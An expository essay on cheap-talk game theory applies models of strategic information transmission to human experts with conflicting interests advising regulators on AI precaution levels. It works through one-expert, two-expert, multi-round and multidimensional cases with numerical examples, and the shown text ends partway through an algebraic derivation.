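# Getting honest risk advice from several AI experts with conflicting interests

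## How much will one expert with a stake in the answer reveal?

The people who decide how much precaution an AI system needs seldom know the most about it. A regulator, minister or company board must decide how much testing comes before release, who gets access, and whether to release the system at all, and they depend on specialists for advice. Many of these specialists have a stake in the decision. Some work for the developers and hold shares in them. Some are paid by donors who want to reduce AI risk. Others have argued in public for years that the danger is grave, or that it is overblown, and would look foolish if the decision went the other way. The AI risk panels at work in 2026 differ in which of these specialists they admit. Having a stake doesn't make a specialist a liar, but it raises doubt about how much of what they know will reach the person who has to decide.

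Economists have studied that doubt since the early 1980s, mostly with small mathematical models. In the founding model, one expert advises one decision-maker about a single number. Its main result is that the expert reveals a rounded version of what he knows, and the rounding gets coarser as his interests move further from the decision-maker's.

### The terms

The decision-maker is the person or body that receives the advice and chooses the action. An expert is an informed adviser who cares which action the decision-maker chooses. The state is the unknown fact that the advice is about. In the running example, the state is the level of precaution, between 0 and 1, that the decision-maker would choose if she knew everything. A level of 0 might mean release without conditions, and 1 might mean no release at all. This single number combines many factors, such as what the system can do, how easily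 people could misuse it, and how well the safeguards hold. A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the usual justification, which is that the real situation has many dimensions but the only one that matters for the choice is which action would be best.

An expert's bias, b, is his preferred action minus the decision-maker's in the same state. He wants more precaution than she does if b is positive and less if it is negative. With b = 1/12, about 0.083, an expert who knows that the right level for her is 0.50 prefers 0.583. Two experts are like-biased if they want to move the decision in the same direction and opposed if they want to move it in opposite directions. A pair of opposed experts can sometimes reveal far more than either would alone. An extremist is an expert so biased that, in every state, he prefers the most extreme action the decision-maker could justify to the one that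 is right for her.

Cheap talk is advice that takes no effort or money to give, that nobody can check and that binds nobody. An example is an expert telling a hearing, "In my judgement this model is not dangerous." Verifiable evidence is evidence that an expert can withhold but cannot forge, such as test logs that the decision-maker's staff can authenticate. Delegation means letting an expert or a subcommittee decide, or adopting their report unchanged.

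An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. In a full-revelation equilibrium the decision-maker learns the state exactly, while in a babbling equilibrium the advice carries no information and she ignores it. The measure used for every equilibrium is expected loss, the average squared gap between her action and the right action, so lower is better. Squaring gives large errors much more weight, so one error of 0.4 adds as much to the loss as sixteen errors of 0.1.

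### Interests and beliefs

A conflict of interest differs from an honest difference of belief, although the two can look much alike from the outside. Valsecchi's *Learning from Experts* (2008) divides the research on expertise roughly along this line. In the game-theoretic work, the expert and the decision-maker agree on what each piece of evidence would mean, but the expert has seen evidence that the decision-maker has not, and he may want a different outcome. In the work based on Bayesian decision theory, the expert states his probability honestly, but the decision-maker does not know what evidence he saw, so she must work out how much his probability should change her own. Valsecchi finds that the results of the two traditions connect very poorly because they start from such different premises.

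Two experts read the same evaluation of a new system. One puts the chance that it could help an amateur do serious harm at one in a hundred, the other at one in five. If they would choose the same precaution once they agreed on the chance, they differ in belief, and it helps the decision-maker to ask each for his reasons. If they agreed on the chance but one still wanted a longer delay because his donors do, or a shorter one because his shares would suffer, they differ in interest, and more argument about the evaluation will not settle the disagreement. Real advisers differ in both ways, and a belief can also give an expert a motive to mislead. If he is convinced that the decision-maker starts out far too optimistic, he has a motive to overstate his findings for her own good. Crawford and Sobel's model isolates the conflict of interest, because its two players share every belief except about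 the one fact that only the expert has learned.

### Why she cannot take an exact number at face value

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets up the problem in general terms, but nearly everyone works with its simplest case, as does the running example. The state s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The expert learns s, while the decision-maker knows only its distribution. He sends her any message he likes, and she then chooses an action a. Her loss is (a − s)² and his is (a − s − b)², where b is his bias, which she knows. This is called a cheap talk model because the message itself appears in neither loss.

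With squared losses, her best action after any message is the average of the states in which the expert would have sent it. If she has learned nothing, she chooses 1/2.

Suppose the expert reports the true state and the decision maker acts on his report. Let his bias be b = 1/12 and the true state be 0.50. If he says "0.50", she chooses 0.50, which is 1/12 short of what he wants. If he says "0.583", he gets exactly what he wants, with no penalty for lying. So he says "0.583", and he adds 1/12 in every other state too, until he runs out of room near the top of the scale. She can anticipate this and subtract 1/12 from whatever he says. But then he does better by adding 2/12, and she does better by subtracting 2/12, and so on without end. Full revelation therefore fails for any nonzero bias, however small. It fails even though she knows his bias exactly, because precise reports let him shift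 her action by the small amount he wants.

### Why she can believe a range

If the expert can't use precise language and can say only "low" or "high", both the expert and the decision-maker can take "low" to mean a state below some break point t and "high" to mean a state above it. The decision-maker then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high".

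Will he use the words as she understands them? That depends on where t lies, and there is only one place where the arrangement holds. When the state is exactly t, the expert must be indifferent between the two words. If he strictly preferred "high" there, he would also prefer it in states slightly below t, and "low" would no longer mean what she takes it to mean. His ideal action in state t is t + b, and since his loss grows equally in both directions, indifference requires t + b to lie exactly halfway between the two actions:

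t + b = ½ [ t/2 + (1 + t)/2 ] = t/2 + 1/4, so that t = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 1/12, the break between "low" and "high" comes at 1/3. The decision-maker chooses 1/6 after "low" and 2/3 after "high". At the break, the expert's ideal choice is 5/12, which is 1/4 away from both. If the state is 0.30, he would like her to choose 0.383. Saying "low" leads her to choose 0.167, which is 0.217 below his ideal, and saying "high" leads her to choose 0.667, which is 0.283 above it, so he truthfully says "low". If the state is 0.35, "high" brings her closer to his ideal, so he again tells the truth. He would still like her to choose 1/12 above the true state, but saying "high" when the state is low would raise her choice by 1/2 and leave it further from his ideal.

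A break in the middle would not hold, although it looks fairer. With t = 1/2, she would choose 1/4 after "low" and 3/4 after "high", and the expert would then say "high" in every state above 5/12, including states such as 0.45 that are below the break. If she moved the break to 5/12, he would say "high" from 3/8 upwards, and if she moved it again, from about 0.354. Each adjustment halves the break's remaining distance to 1/3, where it settles.

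The ranges are unequal, and an expert's advice is more detailed when it goes against his own interest. An expert who wants more precaution than the decision-maker does is fairly precise when he reports that little is needed (the state lies in the lowest third) and vague when he reports that much is needed (it lies somewhere in the upper two thirds). For a developer's expert with a bias of −1/12, the pattern is reversed. His break lies at 2/3, so his warnings place the state in the top third and his reassurances cover everything below it.

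### More ranges, and a limit to their number

An expert with a smaller bias can use more ranges. The expert must be indifferent between the two neighbouring ranges at every break, so each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. The MIT lecturer explains the 4b without algebra. If two neighbouring ranges had the same length, their midpoints would average to the break point, and the expert there would prefer the higher range. To make him indifferent, the average must rise by b, so the upper midpoint must rise by 2b. The top of the upper range must then rise by 4b, because the midpoint moves only half as far.

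The lengths have to add up to 1. With N ranges, as Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, restate the result, the lowest range has length

(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N,

and the arrangement exists only if that is positive, in other words only if b is smaller than 1/(2N(N − 1)). The greatest possible number of ranges is then

−1/2 + ½ √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

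For b = 1/12, the square root is 5 and the formula gives exactly 2. The running example is a borderline case, because a third range would have zero length at this bias and is possible only when the bias is smaller.

Crawford and Sobel proved that an arrangement not made of ranges could not get more out of the expert, because in every equilibrium of their model he in effect reports only which of a finite number of ranges the state falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found some incorrect statements in the original proof of the existence theorem and supplied a correct version; the theorem stands. Sobel (2007) gives a short argument for why the number of ranges must be finite in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes. For any two actions that the decision-maker chooses in some equilibrium, there must be a state t in which the expert likes them equally. He never brings about the lower action in a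 state above t, so the decision-maker, who chooses an average, sets the lower action at t or below. By the same reasoning, she sets the higher action at t or above. But the expert's ideal in that state, t + b, also lies between the two actions, so they must be at least b apart. With squared losses it lies exactly halfway between them, so they must be at least 2b apart. Only a finite number of actions with a fixed minimum gap between them fit on a scale from 0 to 1.

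### What the advice is worth

If the decision-maker knows only that the state lies in a range of length L, and chooses the middle, her average squared error is L²/12. With no advice L is 1, and her expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. With the two ranges of the running example, she faces a range of length 1/3 a third of the time and one of length 2/3 the rest of the time:

(1/3 × 1/9 + 2/3 × 4/9) / 12 = 1/36, or about 0.028.

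The biased expert's single word thus removes two thirds of the loss. For N ranges the same sum works out at

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The 1/(12N²) term is the loss if the N ranges were equal. The remaining term is the added loss from their being unequal, and it grows with the square of the bias.

| Bias b | Most ranges possible | Break points | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit (full revelation) | none | 0 |
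| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 1/12 (0.083) | 2 | 0.333 | 0.028 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.083 |

As the adviser's bias grows, the number of ranges drops in jumps, but the loss rises smoothly. When the bias rises from 0.08 to 1/12, the decision-maker loses a whole range but almost no accuracy, because that range was barely more than 0.01 long. The number of grades an adviser uses is therefore a poor guide to how much he reveals. With a bias of 0.20, he still uses two grades, but he says "low" only one time in ten.

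The expert suffers from the vagueness too. Since the decision-maker always chooses the average state given what she has heard, her action is right on average. In the example, she chooses 1/6 a third of the time and 2/3 the rest of the time, which averages to 1/2, the same as with no advice. The expert therefore can't shift her average decision. He can only influence how closely her action tracks the state, and his expected loss is hers plus b², here 0.028 + 0.007 = 0.035. If he could commit beforehand to reporting the exact state, he would lose only 0.007. He would gladly make that promise before learning the state, but once he knew it he would want to break the promise, and cheap talk doesn't bind him to it.

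### Where the advice stops carrying information

As the bias b grows, the break at 1/2 − 2b moves down the scale and reaches zero at b = 1/4. From there on, the expert would say "high" whatever he knew, so the decision-maker learns nothing from it. Suppose an expert with a bias of 1/4 knows that no precaution is needed, so the true state is zero. He would like an action of 0.25. If he is believed, the action is 0, and if he is ignored, it is 1/2, so he dislikes the two outcomes equally. With any larger bias he would rather be ignored than believed, even at zero, where the truth is easiest to admit.

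A bias of a quarter of the whole scale is large but hardly extreme. An expert with this bias still wants a precaution level of only 0.25 in the mildest case, and he wants more precaution in worse cases. An extremist would prefer an action of 1 to an action of 0 even when 0 is right, which requires a bias above 1/2. An adviser who is the only source of cheap talk can therefore become useless well before he becomes an extremist.

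According to Sobel's notes, cheap talk can inform the decision-maker only if the expert wants different actions in different states. This condition does not depend on uniform states or squared losses. A job applicant wants the job whether or not he is qualified, so an employer learns nothing from his claim to be qualified. The same is true of a lobbyist whose client wants no rules on AI under any circumstances. The decision-maker may learn something from the lobbyist's documents if she can check them, but nothing from his opinion.

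### Babbling, and the choice among equilibria

Babbling is an equilibrium at every level of bias, even zero. If the decision-maker will choose 1/2 whatever the expert says, he gains nothing by choosing his words carefully. If his words are unrelated to the state, she is right to choose 1/2, so neither can do better by changing alone. An advisory committee is stuck in a similar situation when nobody reads its reports and its members therefore put no effort into them. There is an equilibrium for each number of ranges, from one (babbling) up to the greatest possible. For b = 0.01 that gives seven different predictions, with losses from 0.083 down to 0.003.

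Theorists usually study the equilibrium with the most ranges, traditionally because both sides prefer it before the state is known. Crawford and Sobel showed that they do under an extra technical condition, which the uniform case meets. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this reason compelling. Once the expert has learned the state, his preferences among the equilibria depend on what he learned. In the running example, an expert who knows that the state is 5/12 has an ideal action of 1/2, so he likes no equilibrium better than the one in which the decision-maker ignores all advice and chooses 1/2.

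Chen and colleagues propose a different test, called "no incentive to separate". Suppose an expert knows that the state is 0 and could prove it. If he would rather prove it than accept the equilibrium decision, the equilibrium fails. When b = 1/12, his ideal decision is 1/12. Babbling fails because it leads to a decision of 1/2, while proof would lead to 0, which is much closer to his ideal. The equilibrium with two ranges passes because it leads to 1/6, which is exactly as far from his ideal as 0 is. Chen and colleagues prove that, under the same technical condition, only the equilibrium with the most ranges passes. To support the test, they add realistic impurities to the game: either some experts always tell the truth and some decision-makers take every word literally, or lying leaves the expert slightly worse off. They then let the impurities shrink towards nothing and consider only equilibria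 in which higher states never bring lower messages. The equilibria that survive all pass the test. This seems the better argument for expert panels, since most contain at least one person who would not shade the truth.

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) show in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* that learning can lead to the same equilibrium. They assume that messages have an agreed order, as grades on a risk scale do, that the expert never gives a higher grade to a lower risk, and that the decision-maker never responds to a higher grade with a lower action. If each side then keeps adjusting to the other, as in the creeping break point above, the process ends at the equilibrium with the most ranges, and the expert uses only the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, an expert with a bias of 1/12 towards precaution would give only fours and fives. The decision-maker would learn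 to read a four as "low", so the inflated grades need not mislead anyone who knows the adviser.

This result depends on how people learn, however. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replaced the expert with a simple reinforcement-learning program that repeats whatever has worked before, and let the decision-maker respond optimally at every step. When the program was biased, none of the Crawford–Sobel equilibria was stable. In the simulations, its messages kept changing in cycles, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium because the program revealed the lower states almost exactly while it kept trying to inflate them. This suggests that an adviser who has not yet settled into a fixed understanding with his audience may reveal more than equilibrium theory allows.

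Talk can achieve more than the equilibrium with the most ranges. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) found that in the uniform case, for almost every level of bias, a small known chance that a random message replaces the expert's own can leave both the expert and the listener better off. Krishna and Morgan had earlier obtained similar gains by letting them talk for more than one round. The loss of 0.028 in the running example is the lowest possible when one expert makes a single, clearly heard statement.

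## Do two experts with opposed interests reveal more than one?

A decision-maker who gets only a rounded answer from one expert can ask another. Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) is the standard analysis of what she gains. It keeps the one-expert model's uniform state, squared losses, known biases and cheap talk, and adds another expert. Both experts know the state exactly. One speaks in public, the other hears him and then speaks, and the decision-maker chooses. Since the added expert knows nothing that the other doesn't, he can help only by changing what the other has an incentive to say, which is why the direction of his bias matters so much.

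### A second expert who leans the same way

In Krishna and Morgan's like-biased example, both experts want more precaution than the decision-maker does, one slightly (a bias of 1/40) and the other considerably (1/9). Alone, the mildly biased expert can credibly distinguish four ranges of risk, with breaks at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and an expected loss of 0.008. The strongly biased expert alone can distinguish only two, with a break at 0.278 and an expected loss of 0.033.

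She can't use all four breaks at once, because the extra one, at 0.278, doesn't hold. With it, she would choose 0.189 for a state between 0.1 and 0.278, and 0.289 for a state between 0.278 and 0.3. But when the state is 0.27, the mild expert would like 0.295 and the strong one 0.381, so both prefer 0.289 to 0.189. Whoever speaks first reports the higher range and the other agrees, so that report no longer shows that the state is above 0.278.

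The same thing happens at any break where both experts prefer the higher of the two neighbouring actions. So at every break at least one expert must be content with the lower action, and the mild expert must always be, because he wants a lower action than the strong expert does. By the arithmetic of the one-expert model, each range must then be at least 4 × 1/40 = 0.1 longer than the one below it. The mild expert alone already produces ranges that grow by exactly 0.1, and adding the strong expert can only make some of those increases larger. For example, in one equilibrium the mild expert speaks first and says whether the state lies above 0.452, and if it doesn't, the strong expert says whether it lies below 0.004. The loss is 0.021, which is lower than with the strong expert alone but well over twice the loss with the mild expert alone. She does best to listen to the mild expert and ignore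 the other.

The proof covers only monotonic equilibria, in which a higher state never leads to a lower action. That seems a fair restriction for risk advice, since a panel would be hard to take seriously if worse news sometimes led to laxer rules. The assumption that both experts know the same facts matters more, because a campaigner may be worth consulting if he has run tests that the mild adviser has never seen.

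### Opposed experts who each concede something

The decision-maker now has two experts. The cautious expert, from the running example, has a bias of 1/12, and a developer's expert has a bias of −1/12. Either one alone would leave her with a loss of 0.028.

The simplest way to combine them uses each for the statement that goes against his interest. The cautious expert says whether the state is "low" and the developer's expert says whether it is "high". If neither word applies, she takes the state to lie in the middle. The cautious expert's break requires the middle range to be 4/12 longer than the bottom one, and the developer's expert's break requires the top range to be 4/12 shorter than the middle one. The ranges therefore have lengths 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, with breaks at 2/9 and 7/9, and she chooses 1/9, 1/2 or 8/9. At a state of 2/9 the cautious expert's ideal is 11/36, exactly halfway between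 1/9 and 1/2, so the break holds, and the other break is its mirror image. The expected loss is

(8/729 + 125/729 + 8/729) / 12 = 0.016.

Adding a second expert with opposed interests removed a little over two fifths of the loss that remained with one expert. Most of the remaining vagueness is in the middle of the range, where neither expert has anything to concede.

### Using one expert to check the other

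Krishna and Morgan found a much better equilibrium. The developer's expert speaks first and names a figure m, and the cautious expert then names his own. The decision-maker considers whether, if m were true, the cautious expert would gain from her choosing his figure. If he would, she ignores him and chooses m. Otherwise, she follows him.

If m were the truth, the cautious expert's ideal would be m + 1/12, and he would gain from any action between m and m + 1/6. She therefore rejects figures inside that band and accepts all others. A figure at or below m is a concession. If m were true, he would not prefer a figure of m + 1/6 or more to m, so his proposing one is evidence that m is wrong.

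Suppose the true state is 0.50, the developer's expert wants a result of 0.417, and the cautious expert wants 0.583. If the developer's expert truthfully reports 0.50, the cautious expert can obtain 0.50 or less, or 0.667 or more. Since 0.50 and 0.667 are equally far from his ideal, he is willing to confirm 0.50. If the developer's expert reports 0.45 instead, the cautious expert can obtain 0.617, which is close to his ideal, and he asks for it. If the developer's expert reports 0.55, the cautious expert agrees. Both results are further from 0.417 than 0.50 is, so the developer's expert does best to tell the truth.

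This works up to m = 5/6, because beyond that no action of m + 1/6 exists. The cautious expert then cannot credibly punish an understatement, and the developer's expert would report too low a state. So in that range the developer's expert says only that the state is above 5/6, and the decision-maker chooses 11/12. She learns the exact state five times out of six. Her expected loss comes only from the top range and is (1/6)³/12, or about 0.0004.

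While each expert speaks only once, no rule can close the gap at the top of the scale. Full revelation would require that, in every state, the last speaker could punish a colleague who had shifted the figure slightly in the colleague's own favour. When the experts have opposed biases, the punishment is an action beyond the last speaker's ideal, and near his end of the scale no such action is available. When they are biased in the same direction, the last speaker welcomes the shift, so he won't punish it in any state. Krishna and Morgan use this argument to rule out full revelation for every pair of biased experts.

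### Extremists, and who should speak last

The unrevealed part of the scale is twice as long as the last speaker's bias. If his bias reaches 1/2, the unrevealed part covers the whole scale and he becomes an extremist. He is then no use as the last speaker, because no demand he makes could count against him.

Two opposed extremists therefore reveal nothing, which Krishna and Morgan call the crossfire effect. The expert who speaks last will argue for his own extreme whatever the true state is, so his advice carries no information and cannot deter the first expert from misreporting. The first expert is then in the position of a lone adviser, who stops being informative once his bias reaches 1/4. A minister who watched a televised debate between a spokesman who opposes every rule and an activist who wants every system banned would learn nothing, and her expected loss would stay at 0.083.

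When only one of the two experts is an extremist, the chair should have the extremist speak first, because she learns more that way. If the moderate goes first, he knows that nobody can check him, so with a bias of 1/12 he reveals only what he would have revealed alone, and the loss is 0.028. If the extremist goes first, the checking rule still works, because it requires only that the first speaker dislike how the moderate would respond to a false figure. The loss is then 0.0004, even if the extremist wants no precaution whatever the state.

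The result is most surprising for biases between 1/4 and 1/2. For example, two opposed experts with biases of 0.3 are each useless alone, but consulted in turn they reveal the state exactly when it is at most 0.4, and otherwise reveal only that it is higher. This cuts the loss from 0.083 to 0.018.

### A right of reply

If the problem is that the last speaker can't be a check near his own end of the scale, a round of rebuttal fixes it by letting the other expert speak last there.

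In one version, the developer's expert speaks first. If he names a figure of 1/2 or below, the cautious expert answers and the debate closes under the rule above. If he says only that the state is above 1/2, the cautious expert must name the figure and the developer's expert replies, under the mirror-image rule. In that half of the scale, the developer's expert has plenty of room to punish an exaggeration by asking for a lower figure. The experts can now reveal a state of 0.95, which they could not before. If the cautious expert inflates it to 0.98, the developer's expert can ask for 0.813, and the decision-maker accepts because that is more than 1/6 below 0.98. This would leave the cautious expert far below his ideal, so he says 0.95. The developer's expert also gains nothing by choosing the wrong opening, and the decision-maker learns the state wherever it lies on the scale.

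The remedy fails if some state makes both experts extreme, so that each prefers any outcome on his own side of the truth to the truth itself. That happens when the sizes of the two biases add up to more than 1/2. If both biases are 0.3 in size, it happens for every state between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the debate revealed both 0.45 and 0.55. In a state of 0.55, the cautious expert must be able to keep the outcome from falling below 0.55, or the developer's expert would push it lower. Likewise, in a state of 0.45, the developer's expert must be able to keep it from rising above 0.45. But both experts could argue these ways in the same state, and the outcome can't be both at least 0.55 and at most 0.45. More rounds don't help, because the argument holds for a debate of any length.

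The losses below are for two opposed experts with equal biases, in the equilibria just described.

| Size of each bias | One expert alone | Opposed pair, one turn each | Opposed pair with rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 (0.083) | 0.028 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.018 | more than 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.043 | more than 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

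Babbling is an equilibrium in every row, as it is with one expert. The good outcomes occur only if everyone understands the decision-maker's rule and expects the others to act on it.

### Speaking at the same time

If the experts submit their figures simultaneously, even two biased in the same direction can tell her everything. She uses the lower figure. Suppose both want more precaution than she does and one reports the truth. The other can't raise her action by exaggerating, since she will use the lower figure, and he doesn't want to reduce it, so he reports the truth too. This works however strong their biases are, and the pair with biases of 1/40 and 1/9 would now leave her with no loss. It fails when they speak in turn, because the last speaker hears an exaggerated figure and matches it.

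Opposed experts can also reveal everything this way, but the decision-maker needs a stranger rule. If their biases are 1/12 and −1/12 and they report 0.50 and 0.48, she can't tell which one misreported. To deter both, she must choose an action that neither would have lied to get, which is either at least 0.647 or at most 0.333. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, Krishna and Morgan's companion article from the same year, applies a similar result to legislatures whose members may freely amend what opposed committees propose.

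These equilibria assume that the experts never make an honest mistake, but real specialists who read the same evaluation would rarely give the same number. If both are honest but slightly imprecise, a decision-maker who hears 0.50 and 0.48 should choose about 0.49. Jumping to 0.647 would be absurd, and once the experts expect her not to do it, the threat no longer keeps them honest. The rule for like-biased experts looks milder but has the same weakness. If she averages their figures, as she should when both are honest, each expert can raise her action by raising his own figure.

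Small errors also damage the checking equilibrium. Suppose the developer's expert makes tiny errors, too high as often as too low, and nobody changes his behaviour. Whenever that expert's figure is slightly too low, the cautious expert can get 1/6 more than it by asking. He now slightly prefers that to agreeing, so he asks. The decision-maker then chooses about 1/6 too high almost half the time, and her expected loss rises from 0.0004 to 0.012.

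Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, asked which equilibria with simultaneous messages survive small errors of any form, in the sense that everyone's behaviour stays nearly optimal. Full revelation does not. The equilibria that survive resemble those of the one-expert model, with advice that divides the scale into ranges. Only one expert changes his message at each break, so no expert needs to guess whether a colleague has placed the state on the same side. With opposed experts, the decision-maker does better than with the least biased one alone, but with like-biased experts she again does not. The three-range arrangement with a loss of 0.016 passes Lu's test. The best one that passes for biases of 1/12 and −1/12 has a loss of 0.011 and five ranges, with breaks at 0.067, 0.467, 0.533 and 0.933 that the two experts settle alternately.

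Ambrus and Lu (2013) are more optimistic. In *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, they show that advice can come close to full revelation despite small errors if the scale is long enough compared with the experts' biases. One of their constructions cuts the scale into large blocks and each block into small cells. One expert names the cell's position within its block, and the other names a number that identifies the block only when combined with the first expert's number. If either expert lies, the two numbers point to a place almost a whole block away or further, which is more than a mildly biased expert wants. This works if the experts see the exact state nearly always and err only rarely. If they are always slightly off, they will often disagree about which side of a cell boundary the state is on, and their honest reports will then produce the same large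 jump. Lu rejects the construction for that reason in a later article.

Lu's figures seem the better guide for a regulator. Specialists on AI risk disagree about almost every estimate they give, so she can't treat each discrepancy as proof of a lie. In the running example, using two opposed experts in a way that tolerates errors removes between two fifths and three fifths of the loss with one expert. That is a large gain, but well short of the full revelation that is possible in the models when nobody errs.

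### When the experts can talk to each other first

Taking the lower of two figures keeps experts who are biased in the same direction honest only if they act separately. Lu points out that if they can coordinate, they can all report slightly more than the truth. With biases of 1/40 and 1/9, two experts could each add 0.025 to the true figure. The decision-maker would then act on that inflated figure, and both experts would be better off. Neither would have a reason to break the agreement, since lowering his own figure would only lower her action.

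Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, studied a related setting in which a decision-maker must choose between two actions and experts lose something by reporting falsely. No procedure with simultaneous reports works if the experts can talk beforehand, even if they can't make binding agreements. Consulting experts who share a bias one after another also fails, because they can agree that each will give the same false report as long as everyone before them has. If one of them reports truthfully, the decision-maker picks the action that none of them wants, so they all have a reason to keep to the agreement.

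Experts with opposed interests have less to agree on. Lu's *Monotonic Cheap Talk* (2018) gives a rule that protects the decision-maker even if any group of experts colludes. The decision-maker turns each message into a whole number, adds the numbers, and acts on the total. In the three-range arrangement, the cautious expert would say 0 for "low" and 1 otherwise, and the developer's expert would say 1 for "high" and 0 otherwise. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 lead to actions of 1/9, 1/2 and 8/9. When the state is 0.50, the cautious expert would like a higher action but is already giving his highest number, while the developer's expert would like a lower one and is already giving his lowest. Each could get what he wants only if the other changed his number, and the other wants the opposite. The rule only covers the experts' choice of messages, so if one expert could pay the other to change sides, the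 decision-maker would need different safeguards.

An expert who only pretends to oppose the other does similar damage, even if the two have no agreement. If the expert who supposedly sides with the developer secretly wants more precaution, then under the checking rule he can report 0.55 when the true state is 0.50, the cautious expert will confirm it, and the decision-maker will take the confirmation as proof. She needs to know which way each expert leans, and she may not be able to tell from the usual labels.

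### Deciding whether to regulate at all

Ministers often face a choice with only two options, such as whether to require a licence for a class of AI systems, which leaves no middle option for an expert to settle for. *Regulation with Interested Experts* (Johnston 2012), a draft on regulatory agencies in general, models this choice with two experts. One wants regulation even if its benefits are low, and the other opposes it even if they are high. Both care only about the outcome, except that lying, unlike telling the truth, burdens them. Johnston interprets this burden as a pang of conscience or the work of making a false report look sound.

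Suppose regulation costs 6 and brings benefits of either 10 or 2, with a 40% chance of 10. Expected benefits are 5.2, so without advice the regulator does nothing. If she consults only the pro-regulation expert, he always reports high benefits when they are high. When they are low, he lies as often as he can while keeping her willing to act on his word, which here is two times out of three. After a "high" report, the chance that benefits are high is then one half, so expected benefits are 6 and she is indifferent between regulating and doing nothing. The advice changes her decision some of the time, but on average it is worth nothing to her.

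The regulator can learn something when two experts with opposed interests report at the same time. The pro-regulation expert says "low" only if benefits are low, and the anti-regulation expert says "high" only if they are high, so she can be certain whenever the two agree. When they disagree, she is again indifferent between regulating and not, which requires the pro-regulation expert's rate of lying to be two thirds of his opponent's. If the opponent hides high benefits half the time, the pro-regulation expert's rate falls from two thirds to one third, and the regulator gains 0.8 on average, half of the 1.6 that perfect information would bring her. Johnston's claim that competition always helps is sound, but his conditions fix only the ratio of the two lying rates, so the gain could be almost anything between nothing and the full 1.6.

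Each expert's willingness to mix truth and lies depends on how often the decision-maker regulates after a split report, and the two experts generally need different probabilities. If a lie costs 1, the pro-regulation expert needs a probability of 1/2 and his opponent needs 5/6. Johnston proposes paying one of them for reporting against his interest. In this example, paying the pro-regulation expert 2/3 each time he reports low benefits raises the probability he needs to 5/6 as well. (This figure comes from the draft's indifference conditions, because its formula for the payment contains a slip.) Such payments are less necessary when lying costs more. If a lie cost 1.5 or slightly more in this example, both experts could be fully honest without any payment.

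*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) also penalises lying, but in its model the penalty grows with the size of the lie and the state can take any value. Adding a second, opposed source challenges the first but brings distortions of its own. The paper finds that the decision-maker benefits if the second source's penalty for lying is high enough, because its distortions then shrink while it still restrains the first. If the two sources are mirror images of each other, she always benefits. Both findings depend on comparing the same kind of equilibrium with and without the second source. A sufficiently sceptical decision-maker can get almost full information from one source, and then a second can leave her worse off.

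In practice, this favours opponents who have something to lose by misleading her, such as a testing laboratory that depends on its reputation, over a campaign group that would lose nothing by making a false claim.

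## Can each expert be trusted on a different part of the risk?

So far the state has been a single number, but most decisions about an AI system involve several hazards. An expert who would exaggerate the overall danger may have no reason to mislead anyone about which hazard is worse. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that with several hazards, a decision-maker can in principle learn the state exactly if two experts both know it and their biases point in different directions, however large those biases are.

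### Two hazards, two questions

Suppose she must set one level of precaution against misuse, such as people using the system for cyberattacks, and another against loss of control, where the system acts against its operators' wishes. The state is now a pair of numbers, the right level for each risk. Each number is a change from the current rules, positive for tighter and negative for looser, and for now neither has a limit. Her loss is the squared error on misuse plus the squared error on loss of control.

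Each expert's bias is now also a pair of numbers, the first for misuse and the second for loss of control. Expert 1 has bias (1, 1), so he wants one unit more precaution against each hazard than she does, perhaps because his donors fear every kind of AI. Expert 2 has bias (1, −1), so he wants one unit more against misuse and one unit less against loss of control, perhaps because his firm sells protection against cyberattacks and competes for the same budgets.

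Both experts know that the right levels are 0.6 for misuse and 0.2 for the other risk. She asks expert 1 only for the misuse level minus the other level, and expert 2 only for the sum of the two. They answer privately and at the same time. Expert 1 says 0.4 and expert 2 says 0.8. Half of 0.8 + 0.4 is 0.6, and half of 0.8 − 0.4 is 0.2, so she learns both levels.

Neither expert has a reason to lie. Expert 2's answer fixes the sum of the two precaution levels at 0.8, so expert 1 can only move precaution from one hazard to the other. He would like levels of 1.6 for misuse and 1.2 for loss of control. If he truthfully reports a difference of 0.4, she chooses 0.6 and 0.2, each one unit lower than he would like, and his loss is 2. If he says 0.6 instead, she chooses 0.7 and 0.1, and his loss rises to 0.9² + 1.1² = 2.02 because he loses more on loss of control than he gains on misuse. Expert 2 would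 like levels of 1.6 and −0.8. Expert 1's answer fixes the difference, so expert 2 can only raise or lower both levels together, and overstating the sum by 0.2 also raises his loss from 2 to 2.02.

The algebra is short. Let e be the error in her action, again a pair of numbers, and b an expert's bias. His loss is

|e − b|² = |e|² − 2(b·e) + |b|²,

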